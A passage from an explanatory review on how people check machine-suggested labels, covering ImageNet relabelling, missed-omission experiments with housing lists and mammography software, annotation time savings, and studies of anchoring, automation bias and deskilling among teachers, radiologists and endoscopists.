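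Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set by showing people up to eight candidate labels at once. Five annotators answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each candidate, with instructions to say "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The team discarded the other 3,163 photographs because they had no label. Judged against the new labels, the original ones were right 90.02% of the time, and two image models scored slightly higher, at about 90.5%.

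Showing candidates together helps people find the best label, but it doesn't ensure that the list is complete. Beyer and colleagues chose six models to supply the candidates because those six covered 97.1% of the labels that five experts had picked for 256 test photographs. But the experts had picked from a longer list produced by 19 models. If none of the 19 proposed a label for the ball beside the husky, the experts could not pick one, so the omission would not lower the 97.1%.

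To save work, the team also kept the original label without human review for the 25,111 photographs, about half of the set, where all the models agreed with it. Agreement among models is fair evidence that a label is acceptable, but weaker evidence that the photograph contains nothing else, because the models may all have missed the same object.

### ImageNet since 2020

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) has since superseded both studies with a more thorough relabelling, in which seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects in all 50,000 validation photographs. Their counts make it possible to separate acceptable labels from complete ones.

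| Original ImageNet label | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the only class that applies | 28,685 | 57% |
| Right, but other classes apply too | 15,279 | 31% |
| Wrong | 6,036 | 12% |

The wrong labels include those on 1,886 photographs that show none of the 1,000 classes. The original label was acceptable for 88% of the photographs, but it named every class present in only 57%. The 57% figure is based on classes rather than individual objects, so a photograph of two huskies with the single label "husky" would count as complete. The figure would be lower if every object needed its own label.

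These omissions affected comparisons between models because some of GPT-5.4's correct answers had been counted as errors. On the photographs with at least one valid class, its accuracy rose from 72.5% under the old labels to 77.6% under the new ones, while the accuracy of EVA-02, an image model trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91%.

People find more missing labels when they look harder. Volkov and colleagues counted the photographs with more than one applicable class and got 14.9% using the labels from Beyer and colleagues, 21.6% using those from Tsipras and colleagues, and 33.3% using their own. They attribute their higher figure to having first asked annotators to label every object they could find. Annotators zoomed in and found objects only a few dozen pixels across, which they could recognise only from the surroundings, so the labels depended on how long each person had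 searched.

The team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out when a person first looks at the photograph. It also needed rules for cases such as a toy gun or a face in a mirror. Five or more objects of the same class could share one box, with no record of how many there were. A project has to make decisions like these before the question "Is anything missing?" has a definite answer.

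The annotators could see boxes from one model and 20 suggested classes from another, and Volkov and colleagues warn that such suggestions may have influenced them. The suggestions also exposed real mistakes. In an earlier case study by the same group, annotators re-examined difficult photographs on which GPT-4o disagreed with them. In about half of these cases, they accepted its answer or added it to their own.

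### Homes missing from a list

The ImageNet studies show that confirmed labels can be incomplete, but they don't show whether seeing an incomplete answer makes people worse at noticing what is missing. Testing this requires removing right answers on purpose and seeing whether people put them back, as Stephanie Eckman did with lists of homes.

A household survey needs a list of every home in the chosen areas before it can draw a sample. Workers called listers either write the list from scratch or update an existing one in the field. Updating is a dependent check that explicitly includes adding missing homes as well as deleting those that don't exist.

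Eckman (2010), in *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and Their Effects on Survey Estimates*, studied 49 areas across the United States, all part of a national survey of family life. The survey's staff had already listed the homes in each area. A second lister made a new list from scratch. A third updated a copy of the original list, which Eckman had altered by removing 556 homes (5.9% of the total) and adding 421 false ones.

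She made the false homes plausible. A building with three flats might gain a fourth, or number 510 might appear between 508 and 512. The 11 people who updated the lists had each worked as interviewers for four to 14 years before joining the survey.

The listers confirmed 24.9% of the false homes. The table compares the two methods in the 46 areas where Eckman could fully match the addresses across all three lists.

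| Share that listers included | Starting from scratch | Updating the altered list |
|---|---|---|
| Homes that Eckman left on the list | 86.7% | 96.1% |
| Homes that she removed | 81.7% | 64.7% |
| False homes that she added | 6.6% | 25.1% |

Listers who updated the list included removed homes at a rate 31.4 percentage points lower than other homes. Some of that gap arose because the removed homes were harder to find. Listers who started from scratch, without seeing the altered list, also included the removed homes at a lower rate, by 5.0 points. Subtracting this leaves a drop of about 26.5 points due to the removal itself.

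The same comparison lowers the estimated effect of the false homes, because listers who started from scratch also recorded 6.6% of them. Either a few of the homes Eckman invented really existed or some addresses were wrongly matched. Being on the list raised a false home's chance of inclusion by 18.5 percentage points, a smaller effect than that of the omissions. Omissions also affected more listers. All 11 left out at least one home that had been removed from the list, while nine confirmed at least one false home.

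Listers were least likely to restore missing homes when the omission was as large as an entire apartment building. They were 27 percentage points more likely to restore a removed single-family house than a home in such a building. Overall, removing homes from the list made listers 34.3 points less likely to include those in multi-unit buildings and 22.9 points less likely to include single-family homes.

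Eckman expected listers to trust a list less if it contained more mistakes, so she altered the list more in some areas than in others. In the least altered areas, she removed 3.4% of homes and added 2.6%. In the most altered, she removed 6.3% and added 5.3%. More errors did not make the listers more sceptical. The effect of removing homes rose from 18.8 points in the least altered areas to 27.2 points in the most altered, and the effect of adding false homes rose from 17.3 to 23.7 points. After she controlled for other differences, only the increase for removed homes was statistically significant.

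The reason is unclear. Several listers told Eckman that when they couldn't enter a locked building, they could only trust the list. But if they had treated the list as an authority, they should have relied on it less when it contained more mistakes. Eckman suggests that even her worst lists may not have contained enough errors for listers to notice. Training may explain some of the false homes, since she had heard trainers say "When in doubt, list it", but that advice would not lead anyone to leave out a real home.

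The list also helped listers include the homes that were on it: they included 96.1% of these homes with the list and 86.7% without it. Using the list therefore raised coverage by 9.4 points for homes it contained and lowered coverage by 17.0 points for homes it lacked. At these rates, a list would have to lack about 36% of the homes before listers starting from scratch would find more. This calculation favours the list, because Eckman had no perfect record of the homes in each area. She measured both methods against the original list, so homes that its makers had missed do not count against either method.

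Eckman also found little evidence that including the missed homes would substantially change the survey's results. A survey can still be accurate if the people it misses resemble those it includes.

### When the software leaves no mark

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of X-rays with the software's marks, and another 19 judged the same sets without them. Half of the sets showed cancer, and the software had failed to mark the right place for about half of those cancers.

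Readers who had the software detected a smaller share of the cancers. The difference was largest for cancers that the software had not marked correctly. A wrong rating can also sway a radiologist, but when a cancer is unmarked, the reader has no rating to disagree with. Readers may have taken the lack of a mark as a sign of healthy tissue, or searched less outside the marked areas.

The two groups were different people, so differences in skill could explain part of the gap. The researchers also deliberately chose a set with far more software failures than a screening clinic would see, so the results cannot be used to estimate how many cancers such software causes clinics to miss. They do suggest that omissions can mislead people even when nobody has asked them to confirm anything, since the readers were deciding whether each woman needed further tests and were free to search the whole image.

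### SAM 3's two checks

Meta's image model SAM 3 outlines every object that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". The paper *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team produced the model's training data by asking separately about wrong outlines and missed objects.

One AI model proposes phrases for a photograph, and another draws outlines for each phrase. A checker then accepts or rejects each outline, depending on whether it matches the phrase and follows the object's edges well. A different checker decides whether the accepted outlines cover every object that the phrase describes. If they don't, a person adds the missing outlines by hand. In the first phase of the project, people did all of this checking, and each of them worked on only one of the two questions.

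For the photograph with the huskies, the phrase might be "dog". The first checker would accept a good outline of the dog in the foreground. The second would notice that the dog behind the sofa had no outline and send the photograph for correction. Neither would report the ball, because they were asked only about dogs. The ball would get an outline only if the AI model had also proposed "ball" as a phrase, so the second check can find missing objects only of the kinds the model has proposed.

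Carion and colleagues timed four ways of doing the work on photographs of food and drink. The times below are in seconds for one phrase and one photograph.

| Method | Object present | Object absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person outlines everything, given only the phrase | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| A person starts from the model's outlines | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People do both checks, then correct | 207 | 30 | 50 |
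| AI does both checks, then people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

The averages are consistent with the other columns, given that 88.5% of the phrases name something that is not in the photograph. Doing both checks cut the average time by 42%, from 86 to 50 seconds. Almost all of that saving came from photographs with nothing to outline. When the object was present, the two checks and the correction took 207 seconds, about the same as working directly from the model's outlines. If half the phrases named something in the photograph, rather than 11.5%, the saving would be only about 14%.

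The AI checkers learned from the answers people gave in the first phase. According to Carion and colleagues, the AI checkers matched or surpassed human checkers on both questions. On new kinds of photograph, the AI was typically as good as people at judging outlines without further training, but it was worse at noticing missed objects until it had learned from a few thousand new examples.

This weakness matters for the 23-second figure because neither SAM 3 nor the AI checkers had trained on the food and drink photographs used for the timing. If the AI wrongly classifies a photograph as having every object outlined, no person corrects it and the omission stays. Carion and colleagues argue that all four methods produce labels of similar quality, but they infer this from the AI checkers' accuracy. In a separate experiment on the same kind of photograph, they say the data that people had not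 corrected was lower in quality, mainly because objects were missing.

Carion and colleagues' results for video show that suggestions can also help people find more objects. Annotators who checked and corrected suggested outlines took 40% longer than those who started with only a phrase, but they produced 9% more outlines. The researchers think the suggestions drew attention to places where an object might be. Some of the extra outlines may have been wrong and, unlike Eckman, the researchers had not removed right answers from the suggestions. Still, a suggested answer does not always narrow a person's search, particularly when checking for missed objects is a separate step.

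### What a "yes" has to cover

A "yes" covers omissions only if the interface includes a direct question about them. In the husky photograph, the checker would first judge the label on each box, choosing between "dog", "husky" and "malamute" if the project requires the best label. The checker would then answer a question such as "Does any other animal or toy in this photograph need a box?" The checker also needs a way to draw the missing box, as well as written rules on small, hidden or reflected objects.

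That question has to appear for every photograph, including those where the model found nothing. An interface that shows only the model's boxes gives the checker no reason to open a photograph that has none. A project that can't ask about every photograph can at least record which ones it skipped. Open Images similarly left unchecked classes as "unknown" instead of treating them as absent.

The stored record also needs separate fields for the two answers, so that a later user does not mistake a judgement on one box for a search of the whole photograph.

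People can miss omissions even when asked directly to look for them. Eckman's listers knew that adding missing homes was part of their job, but they still failed to add about 35% of the homes she had removed. A project can measure this kind of error by deleting some correct boxes before the check and counting how many the checkers restore. Adding false boxes would not measure it, because that tests only whether checkers reject wrong boxes they can see.

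The result may still be too optimistic, because the deleted boxes belong to objects that the model found, and the objects it misses on its own may also be harder for people to see.

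## The time, effort and skill that checking takes

The checker needs time, skill and motivation, as well as a well-chosen question. Whether checking is quicker than labelling from scratch depends on how often the model is wrong and how closely the checker looks.

### When checking saves time

A simple formula compares the two ways of working. It needs four quantities:

- v, the time it takes to inspect a prediction
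- k, the extra time it takes to repair a wrong one
- e, the share of predictions that are wrong
- s, the time it takes to label an item from scratch

The checker spends v on every item and a further k on the share e that needs repair. Checking therefore saves time when:

v + ek < s

Suppose that inspecting a photograph's label takes 12 seconds, repairing a wrong label takes another 25 and labelling unaided takes 30. If the model gets 10% of labels wrong, checking takes an average of 14.5 seconds per photograph, so 1,000 photographs take about 4 hours instead of more than 8. If it gets 80% wrong, checking takes an average of 32 seconds, so labelling unaided is faster. The two methods take equally long when the model's error rate equals the unaided labelling time minus the inspection time, divided by the repair time, which here is (30 − 12)/25, or 72%.

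A model can therefore make many errors and still save time, but only because inspection is quick. If the breeds were so alike that inspecting a label took 25 seconds, the break-even error rate would drop to 20%. A model that got 10% of the labels wrong would then save only 2.5 seconds per photograph. Inspection takes longest when the checker has to redo most of the work to judge the answer. A translator who corrects machine output, a job known as post-editing, has to read the original as well as the draft, because a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning.

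The formula also assumes that the checker finds every error. In the photograph example, catching an error takes 37 seconds and missing it takes 12. At an error rate of 80%, a checker who misses half the errors averages 22 seconds. This appears to save 8 seconds per photograph, but it leaves 40% of the labels wrong. A study that measures only time can't distinguish an efficient checker from a careless one. Payment by the item makes the problem worse, because a checker earns about three times as much per minute on an error they miss as on one they catch.

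An experiment by Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, shows inspection and repair times separately. They asked 54 crowd workers to sort customers' questions to a phone company into 21 categories. One group saw all 21 in alphabetical order. Two other groups saw the five categories that a model rated most likely, and could open the full list if none fitted.

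| | No model | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 9.4 s | 8.8 s | 9.1 s |
| Time when the short list was enough | – | 6.5 s | 7.2 s |
| Time when the person opened the full list | – | 14.7 s | 18.4 s |
| Share of questions where the person opened it | – | 29% | 17% |

The short list saved two or three seconds on most questions, but opening the full list used up nearly all of that saving. With the stronger model, workers would have been slower than the unaided group if they had opened the full list for more than about 19% of questions. Some of the delay came from ordering the full list by the model's confidence, which meant that a category's position kept changing. One worker resorted to the browser's search function. The questions for which workers opened the full list were probably also harder and would have taken longer anyway.

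The groups with a model got 79% and 78% of the labels right, compared with 72% for the unaided group, so they did not trade accuracy for speed. Only the gain to 79% was statistically significant.

### Checking or starting from scratch

A project can also make this comparison separately for each item. Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues did this in *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation* (2017) for putting boxes around objects in photographs. A person can verify a box that a detector proposes, which takes about 1.8 seconds, or draw one, which takes 25.5 seconds with an older tool and 7 seconds with a newer one.

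A person who rejects a box has to draw one from scratch, so in this task k equals s. If p is the chance that the proposed box is right, verifying first takes an average of v + (1 − p)s seconds. This is less than s when:

p > v / s

With the newer tool, a box is worth showing if its chance of being right is above 1.8/7, or about 26%. Showing a box with a 50% chance cuts the average time from 7 seconds to 5.3, while showing one with a 20% chance raises it to 7.4. With the older tool, drawing takes so long that the threshold is 7%.

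A detector usually proposes several boxes for an object. Under this method, the person first sees the box they are most likely to accept, then any others above the threshold, and draws one only after rejecting them all. Konyushkova and colleagues prove that this order minimizes the average time if the probabilities of acceptance are known. In practice, a small classifier estimates them from features such as the detector's confidence, the size of the box and the kind of object. It might learn that people are more likely to accept a large box around a cat than a small one around a potted plant.

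The table shows the average seconds per box in a simulation with the faster drawing tool. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together.

| Method | Weak detector | Strong detector |
|---|---|---|
| Always draw | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Verify every proposed box, then draw if none is right | 31.8 | 8.8 |
| Verify one box, then draw if it is wrong | 7.6 | 3.5 |
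| Choose by expected time | 6.8 | 3.4 |

With the weak detector, verifying every box took more than four times as long as drawing. Choosing whether to verify or draw based on expected time saved less than 3% of the time that always drawing took. With the strong detector, this method halved the time, although the simpler rule of verifying one box did almost as well.

The best choice also changed as the detector improved. In another simulation, the detector learned from each batch of finished boxes before proposing boxes for the next. The method selected drawing almost every time at first, then verification more and more often. By the end, 56% of the boxes came from verification.

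These results come from a simulated annotator who always took exactly 1.8 seconds to verify a box and never accepted a bad one. Real people make mistakes, and the method chooses only by time. If someone accepts a badly placed box in 1.8 seconds instead of drawing a good one in 7, the method counts this as a success.

### Why measured savings differ

Studies that timed people report very different time savings. Fernández-Moreno, Guerrero and colleagues (*Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications*, 2026) had three experts assign every pixel in 82 microscope images of steel to one of five classes. Pizzorno (*Correction as Annotation*, 2026) corrected a program's grammatical analysis of 1,804 sentences from medieval Latin inventories. Mesabah, Elhosary and colleagues (*GAIDA*, 2026) timed one person labelling the fields on scanned forms and receipts.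 Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (*Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, 2025) timed five people annotating the meanings of words in Brazilian television news.

| Task | People | From scratch | Correcting a first pass | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, per image | 3 | 102 to 128 min | 20 to 35 min | −78% |
| Latin, per sentence | 1 | Not timed | 2.57 min in round 1, 0.50 min in round 9 | −81% between rounds |
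| Forms, per page | 1 | 1 min 53 s | 36 s | −68% |
| Receipts, per page | 1 | 1 min 39 s | 26 s | −74% |
| Word meanings, per sentence | 5 | 15.0 min | 13.0 min | −13% |

The steel experts saved the most time, 133 of 170 hours, even though the software's first pass was poor. Its average overlap with the final labels was 32% to 49%, depending on the type of steel, so almost every image needed repair. Correcting an image was still much faster than labelling it from scratch. In each type of steel, two classes covered more than 95% of the pixels, and the boundaries between them were long and intricate. Tracing these boundaries by hand is slow but takes little expert judgement, and the software did much of the tracing.

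The software missed almost all of the tiny titanium nitride particles, which make up 0.17% of the pixels but matter more to materials scientists than the common classes. The experts could spend more of their effort on these particles. Fernández-Moreno and colleagues warn that cleaning up a first pass full of fragments or invented boundaries could take longer than labeling an image from scratch.

Annotating word meanings is mostly judgement. Belcavello and colleagues used FrameNet, a database that links words to the situations they evoke. "Buy" and "sell", for example, describe the same transaction from different sides. An annotator chooses among more than 1,400 situations and then marks the participants in the sentence. The software's suggestions included 34% of the participants that the rules required. Annotators accepted 6.6% of its annotations unchanged, so they had to read each suggestion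 and still do much of the work themselves.

The 13% average saving is also unreliable. Annotation took longer with suggestions in seven of the 12 news documents, though in one of these the difference was under a second. In another document, it fell from 19 minutes per sentence to 3. Different people annotated each document in the two phases, so some of these differences may reflect how fast each person works. Annotators also produced 24% more annotations per document with suggestions, partly because they covered more sentences. Some of the time saved may therefore have gone into extra work. An earlier FrameNet experiment by Rehbein and colleagues, which Belcavello and colleagues describe, also found no statistically significant effect on time, although the suggestions improved quality.

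In the form and receipt study, Mesabah and colleagues timed only how long an annotator took to enter or change labels. The annotator could see the right answers throughout, so never had to decide whether a label was right, and the clock stopped when the labels matched those answers. Real annotators need time to decide with or without suggestions, which makes the percentage saving smaller. If deciding added a minute per form in both cases, the saving would fall from 68% to 45%.

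Pizzorno's figures show that correction got faster over nine rounds, but not how much time it saved compared with working unaided. After each round, a new program was trained on all the sentences corrected so far. The share of words whose grammatical links needed correction fell from 54% in the first round to 14% in the fifth, then stayed between 14% and 18%. The time per sentence still fell by another 41% between the fifth and ninth rounds.

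Several things could explain this later fall in checking time. The program's accuracy on parts of speech rose from 82% to 98% over the same rounds, and the correction rate does not count corrections to parts of speech. Practice probably helped too, since ten sentence patterns account for 44% of the inventories. Less careful reading would also have shortened the time. When the same phrase came up in different rounds, Pizzorno analysed it the same way more than 99% of the time, which rules out erratic work but not overlooking the same error consistently. The first round also contained more long sentences, so the time per word fell by 76% over the nine rounds instead of 81%.

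Together, the four studies timed only ten people. In the form, receipt and FrameNet studies, everyone worked first without suggestions and then with them, so practice may account for some of the time saved. The form and receipt annotator worked on the same pages both times, a week apart. The steel experts also labelled the same images both ways, apparently by hand first. In the FrameNet study, the saving was small even though practice should have favoured the suggestions.

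These studies suggest that a machine's first pass saves the most time when it replaces slow manual work and the least when people still have to make the same judgements. One exception is in the SAM 3 timings, where outlining is manual work but starting from the model's outlines cut people's time by only 13% when the object was present.

### An experiment on the effort of correcting

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how the extra work of disagreeing with a prediction affects people's answers. Eckman had earlier run the experiment with altered lists of homes.

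The 2,784 participants were crowd workers in the United States. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. Experts had already established the right answers.

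The experiment varied three things, each with two settings, which gave eight conditions:

- **Correction:** participants who marked a figure as wrong either had to type the right one or could simply move on.
- **First impression:** the first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- **Bonus:** participants either could or could not earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, by being among the most accurate 10%.

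Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure and three with a right one.

Having to type the correct figure made people mark fewer figures as wrong, whether or not they were, so undercorrection rose and overcorrection fell. Overall accuracy was 68% when participants had to supply the figure and 66% when they did not. This difference was statistically significant in the simple comparison but disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

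Accuracy held up only because the two effects offset each other, and that balance depends on how many predictions are wrong. With four wrong figures for every three right ones, overcorrection had to fall by at least a third more, in percentage points, than undercorrection rose. In the set of 1,000 photographs, where 90% of the labels are right, a small fall in overcorrection could outweigh a larger rise in undercorrection. The extra effort might improve the file as a whole while letting more of the model's errors through, a poor result for a project that uses the check mainly to find those errors.

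The accuracy score also omits whether the replacements people typed were right; it measures only whether they judged the AI's figures correctly. When participants did not have to supply a replacement, someone else would still have had to find one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge the figures and another correct them, so that the person judging a figure gains nothing by approving it.

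### Skill, motive and attitudes to AI

The participants caught 82% of typing errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. Finding these errors requires only comparing the figure with the table. The participants caught only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke one of the reporting rules.

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but participants also had to understand them, for example that a figure must cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage. The same difficulty led participants to reject a correct figure from a BlackBerry report. Recognising that it was correct required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A single average catch rate would hide the difference between errors that a project's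 checkers can see and errors they don't understand.

Participants spent about 55 seconds on a table whether the AI's figure was right or wrong, so they did not generally slow down for errors. In a simple comparison, slower participants were no more accurate. After adjustment for other differences, they were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more right answers. Participants chose their own pace, so these results don't show what would happen if everyone were given more time.

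The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. It was small and only one person in ten could win it, so a larger or more certain reward might work better. Many participants may also have been trying as hard as they could already, and more pay would not teach them the difference between two accounting methods. The quality of the first three figures made no meaningful difference either, perhaps because participants judged each table on its own or because three examples were too few to change their opinion of AI.

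Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a six-question survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more right answers. The pattern remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have had some other trait that made them better at the task. In addition, more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favours people who are quick to reject. With a more accurate model, the same suspicion could do more harm than good.

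The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the AI's figures made people more or less accurate. It also used crowd workers, and experts would probably catch more of the errors that involve rules.

### Boredom over a longer day

Ten tables are too few to show what happens to a person who checks labels all day. Beck and colleagues note that typing corrections might feel like more of a burden as a task goes on, which would increase undercorrection. They also cite work by Wu and colleagues, in which people performed better with AI help but were less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone.

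Checking can be less tedious than doing the whole task by hand. The steel experts preferred correcting a first pass to tracing every boundary, because the software had removed the most repetitive part. The benefit is smaller for someone checking photograph labels, since naming a dog was never the tedious part and nine out of ten labels need only a click.

None of the timing studies followed checkers through full working days, so they don't show how long checkers can keep up the measured speeds or how the share of errors they catch changes over the day. A project could find out by placing known errors throughout the day and comparing the share caught in the first and last hours.

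### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known recent test in medicine of Bainbridge's worry about lost practice is the colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviewed, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study ran at four centres in Poland from September 2021 to March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The centres introduced the AI software in late 2021, so the doctors had used it for only a few months.

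The share of unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the decline could have been slight or severe. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

The main objection to this before-and-after design is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. For example, the mix of patients could have changed that winter. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, so even a modest shift in age would affect the detection rate. The odds were still 31% lower after AI was introduced when adjusted for age and sex, but adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded.

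A lower detection rate also doesn't show whether the doctors lost a skill, or which one. In a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have shifted their attention. With software to detect growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about any growth that is found. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. But when a doctor has to work without the software, a missed growth is equally harmful to the patient whether the doctor has lost a skill or only changed habits.

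Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, cites eye-tracking research by Troya and colleagues. When doctors had AI help, their eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image and they mistook normal tissue for growths more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. That would explain worse performance once the marks are gone, but the eye-tracking study measured doctors while they had help, not afterwards.

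In a reply printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, three of the Polish study's authors say that they designed it to generate hypotheses, and they call for trials with proper control conditions. They also point out that if routine use of AI has made doctors worse at unaided work, existing trials that compare examinations with and without AI will overstate how much it helps. Suppose doctors originally found adenomas in 28% of examinations, and now find them in 28% with AI and 22% without it. A trial would show a gain of six percentage points from the AI, although patients would be no better off than before the hospital bought it.

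Other evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant decline in their Norwegian trial, and a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The Polish result is a good reason to test doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it does not establish that routine AI use generally damages skill.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work without AI, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. A labelling project could do the same by asking checkers to label one photograph in ten before they see the prediction. With the times from the first example, this would raise the average time per photograph by 11%, from 14.5 seconds to about 16. The checkers would keep practising the task, and the project would gain 100 blind labels from every 1,000 photographs.

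## Why people accept wrong predictions and reject right ones

Even a skilled, motivated checker with plenty of time may accept a wrong label because it is already on the screen. The argument for trusting confirmed labels assumes that the prediction doesn't sway the checker, and that the checker's own errors don't cancel out the benefit of the check. Researchers have tested these assumptions on teachers, radiologists and army cadets. Their experiments provide clearer evidence that people make mistakes than of why they make them.

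### Four explanations for one mistake

Suppose the model labels a malamute "husky" and the checker clicks "correct". The checker may have started from "husky" and looked for features that fit, which is anchoring. A colleague's suggestion would have had the same effect. The checker may also have given the label extra weight because software produced it, which is automation bias.

The other two explanations have less to do with the label itself. The checker may have become less attentive after two hours of clicking. Or wrong labels may have been so rare that the checker expects each label to be right and needs strong evidence to reject one.

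An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What the experimenter changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Whether people see the first answer | People who see a wrong answer give it more often than people who work blind, whoever it came from |
| Automation bias | Whether the same answer supposedly came from software or a person | People accept the wrong answer more often when they think software gave it |
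| Declining attention | How long people have been working, with the share of errors held constant | The catch rate falls during the session |
| Rarity of errors | The share of errors, with the time on the task held constant | The catch rate is lower when errors are rarer, even early on |

A person's decision to accept or reject a prediction can have more than one explanation. Trusting software more than a colleague is not a bias if the software is more accurate, so a test for automation bias has to take accuracy into account.

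### The same wrong score from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran this kind of test with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The suggested score was always wrong: too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and the exercise deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where one answer was correct and the exercise deserved 2. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and the rest read that an AI had. The teachers then entered their own score.

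With the harsh score, teachers' final marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had suggested the score, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label added 0.3 points to this distance, or 22%. With the lenient score, the averages were about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that is not statistically significant. But this result is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one with the harsh score.

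The list of right and wrong answers determined the fair mark, so teachers had no good reason to give weight to either source. The extra 0.3 points therefore fit the definition of automation bias. But most of the error occurred under either label. Anchoring would explain that, as would the teachers' own marking habits, such as a reluctance to give anyone 2 out of 10. Goulas and colleagues had no group that marked the exercise without a suggestion, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

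It is also unclear why the AI label mattered only for harsh scores. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take severity as a sign of competence, and they attribute about 73% of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so they may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the mark they had just given.

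The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Similarly, participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught fewer errors if they viewed AI favourably.

Not every experiment finds that the label matters. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes one by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made clinicians less accurate by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Telling checkers "a colleague suggested this" is therefore unlikely to solve much of the problem, because they would still see the suggestion.

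### Radiologists and planted ratings

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Every mammogram came with a suggested category that was said to come from an AI. The suggestions were right for all ten mammograms in a training set, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the 40 suggestions that followed, 12 were wrong.

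| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but very experienced readers did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was.

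Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* lists three groups of readers: 11 inexperienced (an average of five months of mammography experience), 11 moderately experienced (13 months) and five very experienced (nearly 11 years). The inexperienced group gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. With so little confidence in themselves, they may have thought it reasonable to follow the AI.

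The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. The gap between 79.7% and 19.8% therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. The radiologists also never saw the same suggestions presented as a colleague's, so despite the paper's title, its results could come from anchoring alone.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The false marks caused the change among inexperienced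 readers, but the study can't show whether marks from a person would have had the same effect.

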